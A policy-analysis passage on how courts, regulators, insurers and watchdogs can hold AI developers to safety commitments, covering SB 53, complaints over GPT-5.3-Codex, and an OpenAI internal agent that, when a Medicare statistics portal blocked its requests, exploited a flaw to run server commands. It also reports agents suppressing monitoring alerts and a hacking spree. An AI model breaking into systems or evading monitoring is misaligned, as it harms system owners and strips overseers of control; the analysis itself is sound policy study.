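Unlike a deception claim, the nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it can reach a company that promises little and is honest about it. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the case gets that far, a judge will have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to decide. But unlike Britain's offshore regulator, the state has to prove its case, and it could sue only after the attack.

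### What an injured person could prove

A person harmed by a model could sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and thereby caused the harm.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and deletes a small firm's records. The developer had promised in its safety framework to monitor every test in which a model can use tools, but the monitoring was off. The firm can use the promise as evidence that monitoring was feasible and that the developer understood why it mattered. If the developer had promised nothing, the firm could cite a rival's framework instead. Neither document would settle the case, because courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as the legal standard itself.

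A promise may also help show that the developer owed a duty at all. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking" alongside product liability and ordinary negligence. Under that doctrine, roughly, someone who takes on the job of protecting others has to do it carefully.

A law that makes frameworks binding, such as SB 53, could strengthen the firm's case. California courts presume negligence when a defendant violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The firm could argue that the missing monitoring violated SB 53. The developer would probably reply that the legislature passed SB 53 to prevent catastrophes, not lost records, and it might well win on that point.

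The firm would gain most from a state-set goal if the developer had kept its promises. If the framework had promised monitoring only for released models, for example, the firm could argue that this fell short of a goal such as "prevent agents from damaging other people's systems, as far as is reasonably practicable". The legislature could also make the developer prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more, as British safety law does in criminal cases. This would help the firm considerably, since only the developer has the test logs.

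Under every arrangement, the firm still has to show which model did the damage. That was possible at Hugging Face because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. It would be much harder if criminals used several models and deleted the evidence.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test about a month after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

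Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with High cyber abilities, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability.

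OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that helped draft SB 53, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

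The dispute was therefore about the meaning of OpenAI's own text and about evidence that OpenAI held. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The Midas Project seems right that OpenAI should have clarified the wording beforehand. However, OpenAI could have met that objection by publishing a clearer but weaker clause the day before the release, without adding any safeguards.

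The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed. Outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the complaint and rejected it or never looked into it. The Midas Project could cite a standard and some public information, but no forum had to answer its complaint.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company gives each new model a risk level from one to three in four areas, including loss of control, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a Fortune report. In September, the Midas Project made a new complaint that OpenAI had published no such levels for Astra or for two releases of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate rating for loss of control, and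 said it had complied with the law. Outsiders can check whether the levels appear in the published reports, but they would need access to OpenAI's files to check whether it assigned them privately.

Under a state-set goal, a regulator could have asked in February whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards, regardless of OpenAI's framework. The break-in five months later shows that someone other than OpenAI should have answered that question. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards, because the break-in involved different models.

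### Officials who ask, and officials who don't act

Many officials asked OpenAI for information after the break-in, with mixed results. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to the company. They had little information to work from. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although the company had used it only internally. According to Mission Local, members of Congress also demanded key records "to little avail".

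On 30 September, Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, which a court can enforce. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The investigation still established that OpenAI knew of more than 80 incidents, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. Legal pressure seems to have produced information that voluntary disclosure hadn't, but not enough detail for the state to judge how serious the other incidents were.

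Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement he signed with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter relaying Politico. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI could weaken its own framework by publishing a new version, but it presumably can't weaken this commitment that way.

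The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive practices nationwide, and it doesn't need an AI law to do so. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents in such an inquiry, but the public usually learns little unless the inquiry ends in a lawsuit or settlement. For a first deception, the FTC usually has to obtain an order, and can seek fines only if the company then violates it.

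Under either a state-set goal or SB 53, strong enforcement powers don't help outsiders if officials choose not to use them. Some American environmental laws address this problem by letting citizens sue. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, affected citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice if the government isn't already pursuing the case. None of the three state AI laws includes such a right. Adding one would make official inaction less damaging, but some groups would bring weak cases, and judges with little technical knowledge would have to decide them.

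In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same consumer law that Bonta used. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, which could be difficult for groups that no agent attacked.

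Opposing an AI company can also be expensive. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project for their communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether competitors had ties to its critics. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small group may have to pay a lawyer before it can respond to a subpoena.

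### The employees' letter

By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower AI development, according to Mission Local. The signatories probably knew more about the technology than most regulators. They could also resign, which would hurt companies that compete for skilled staff. But they could not point to an agreed standard that the companies had failed to meet, and nobody had to answer the letter.

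SB 53 would have helped the signatories only a little, because its whistleblower clauses protect reports of violations and specific dangers, but not a call for the whole industry to slow down. A state-set goal would let a signatory send a regulator evidence that their own company's safeguards were inadequate, even if the company had kept every promise. A legislature would still have to decide whether the industry as a whole was moving too fast.

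Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The suit against OpenAI illustrates this dependence. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta's office publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. From January 2027, his office must publish a yearly report on employees' disclosures under SB 53. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many warnings employees gave but not which companies they concerned.

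### Insurers, investors and business customers

Parties that do business with AI companies can bargain for leverage that no safety law gives them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants $500 million of insurance against damage by its agents. If the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year, the insurer has to charge at least $5 million a year to cover its expected losses. If better monitoring halved that chance, the insurer could take up to $2.5 million off the premium and insist on inspecting the monitoring.

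Insurance premiums give the developer a reason to prevent ordinary damage but a weaker reason to prevent catastrophes. If a disaster cost $100 billion, a policy limited to $500 million would cover 0.5% of it, and the premium would reflect only that part.

Investors could have a stronger reason to care about safety under a state-set goal, because the regulator could halt the business. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion would lose about $3.3 billion in revenue from a month without sales, far more than the typical fine under a state AI law. Investors would therefore want to know before a release whether the regulator was likely to accept the safety case.

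Large business customers can use their contracts to protect themselves against revisions to a developer's safety framework. A bank could require the developer to follow the version in force when they signed, and to give 90 days' notice before weakening it. If the developer changed the public text anyway, the bank could claim damages or leave. A small customer probably has to accept standard terms, and people who aren't customers have no such rights.

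### OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal

The break-in at the Australian health statistics site shows how much difference the arrangements would have made in practice. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server without a password.

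The agent read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later released.

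| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of test and training runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email. | 84 |
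| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it. | 97 |

Australia had something close to a voluntary framework, under which OpenAI decided when to look for incidents and how to report them. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The government could complain, and Prime Minister Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman. The government also set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether Australian law was adequate.

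Computer intrusion is already a crime in Australia, but such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI says its models acted in ways it did not intend. This may explain the appeal of the "failure to prevent" offence that the government later agreed to consider.

**Under a legally binding framework**, the result depends on how the law defines an incident. In the next table, we assume that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August and that each rule already applied to it.

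| Rule | Would it have covered the break-in? | Deadline if it did | Who would have received the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Probably not. Nobody died or suffered an injury, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| **New York and Illinois** | Probably not, for the same reasons. | 15 August | State agencies |
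| **EU code of practice** | Doubtful. Officials would have to consider the breach serious, and it took place in Australia during an internal test. | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
| **Australia's 2026 plan** | Unclear, because the government hasn't defined "incident". | "Rapid" notification | The Australian government |

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, its ordinary reporting duty wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. A confidential report would have gone to an office in California while the flaw in the Australian portal remained open. The owner of the affected system needs this information before a regulator that may use it to learn about AI.

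**Under a state-set goal**, Australian law might have required developers to keep their agents out of other people's systems as far as is reasonably practicable, and to notify both the regulator and the system's owner within 72 hours of discovering a break-in. Services Australia would then have heard about the break-in by 15 August instead of 10 September. That is a large improvement, but still 57 days after the break-in, because OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 54 days.

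The regulator could have shortened that period only by demanding better monitoring before the agent ran. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it wasn't reasonably practicable to monitor an agent that had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. If OpenAI had cited the cost, the regulator could reasonably have asked why it was too much in June, given that OpenAI accepted an extra computing cost of about 20% in August to monitor its models closely.

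A state-set goal might not have helped. If it had covered only disasters with more than 50 casualties, the break-in would have been at most a warning sign, and the regulator would have needed a separate rule requiring companies to report near misses. An Australian regulator would also have had little control over tests run in California. Its main threat would have been to restrict OpenAI's business in Australia.

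The government caused some of the delay, since the email's contents took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public knows this because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the government tabled almost 100 pages on 23 November. Parliament gave her a forum to question the government's conduct, but the documents include OpenAI's messages to officials and not its internal discussions.

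### Would stronger leverage make companies say less?

Much of California's complaint relies on OpenAI's own publications. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and later research that found more capable models harder to supervise. Lawyers at another company might conclude that it should not publish such findings. If enough companies did that, outsiders would have less evidence to use when exercising their stronger legal rights.

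Some evidence suggests that companies resist disclosure. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law requiring AI developers to reveal what data they train on, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But that case is about trade secrets and doesn't show that fear of liability makes safety reports shorter. OpenAI's publications in the autumn of 2026 are modest evidence against that effect, because the company kept releasing unflattering findings after Bonta's office had begun to investigate. The publications might have been more detailed without the investigation, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

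A company that thinks only about money will disclose an incident if disclosure costs less than the penalty for hiding the incident multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If disclosure would bring $10 million in legal costs and the chance of getting caught is 10%, hiding the incident is cheaper unless the penalty exceeds $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation. If embedded evaluators and protected employees raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty above $20 million would be enough to make disclosure cheaper.

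A legislature can also reduce the legal risk of disclosure. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid repairs. The Australian committee's proposal to limit penalties based on reported information has a similar purpose. But if such protection covered the incident itself, a company could escape responsibility for careless testing by reporting it promptly.

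Vague wording protects a company under SB 53, but under a state-set goal it doesn't lower the standard and could lead the regulator to reject the safety case. The regulator's stronger leverage would also give the company more reason to hide a bad test result, because that result could stop a release worth billions of dollars. The regulator would therefore need its own access to the test records, or people inside the company who could tell it what was missing.
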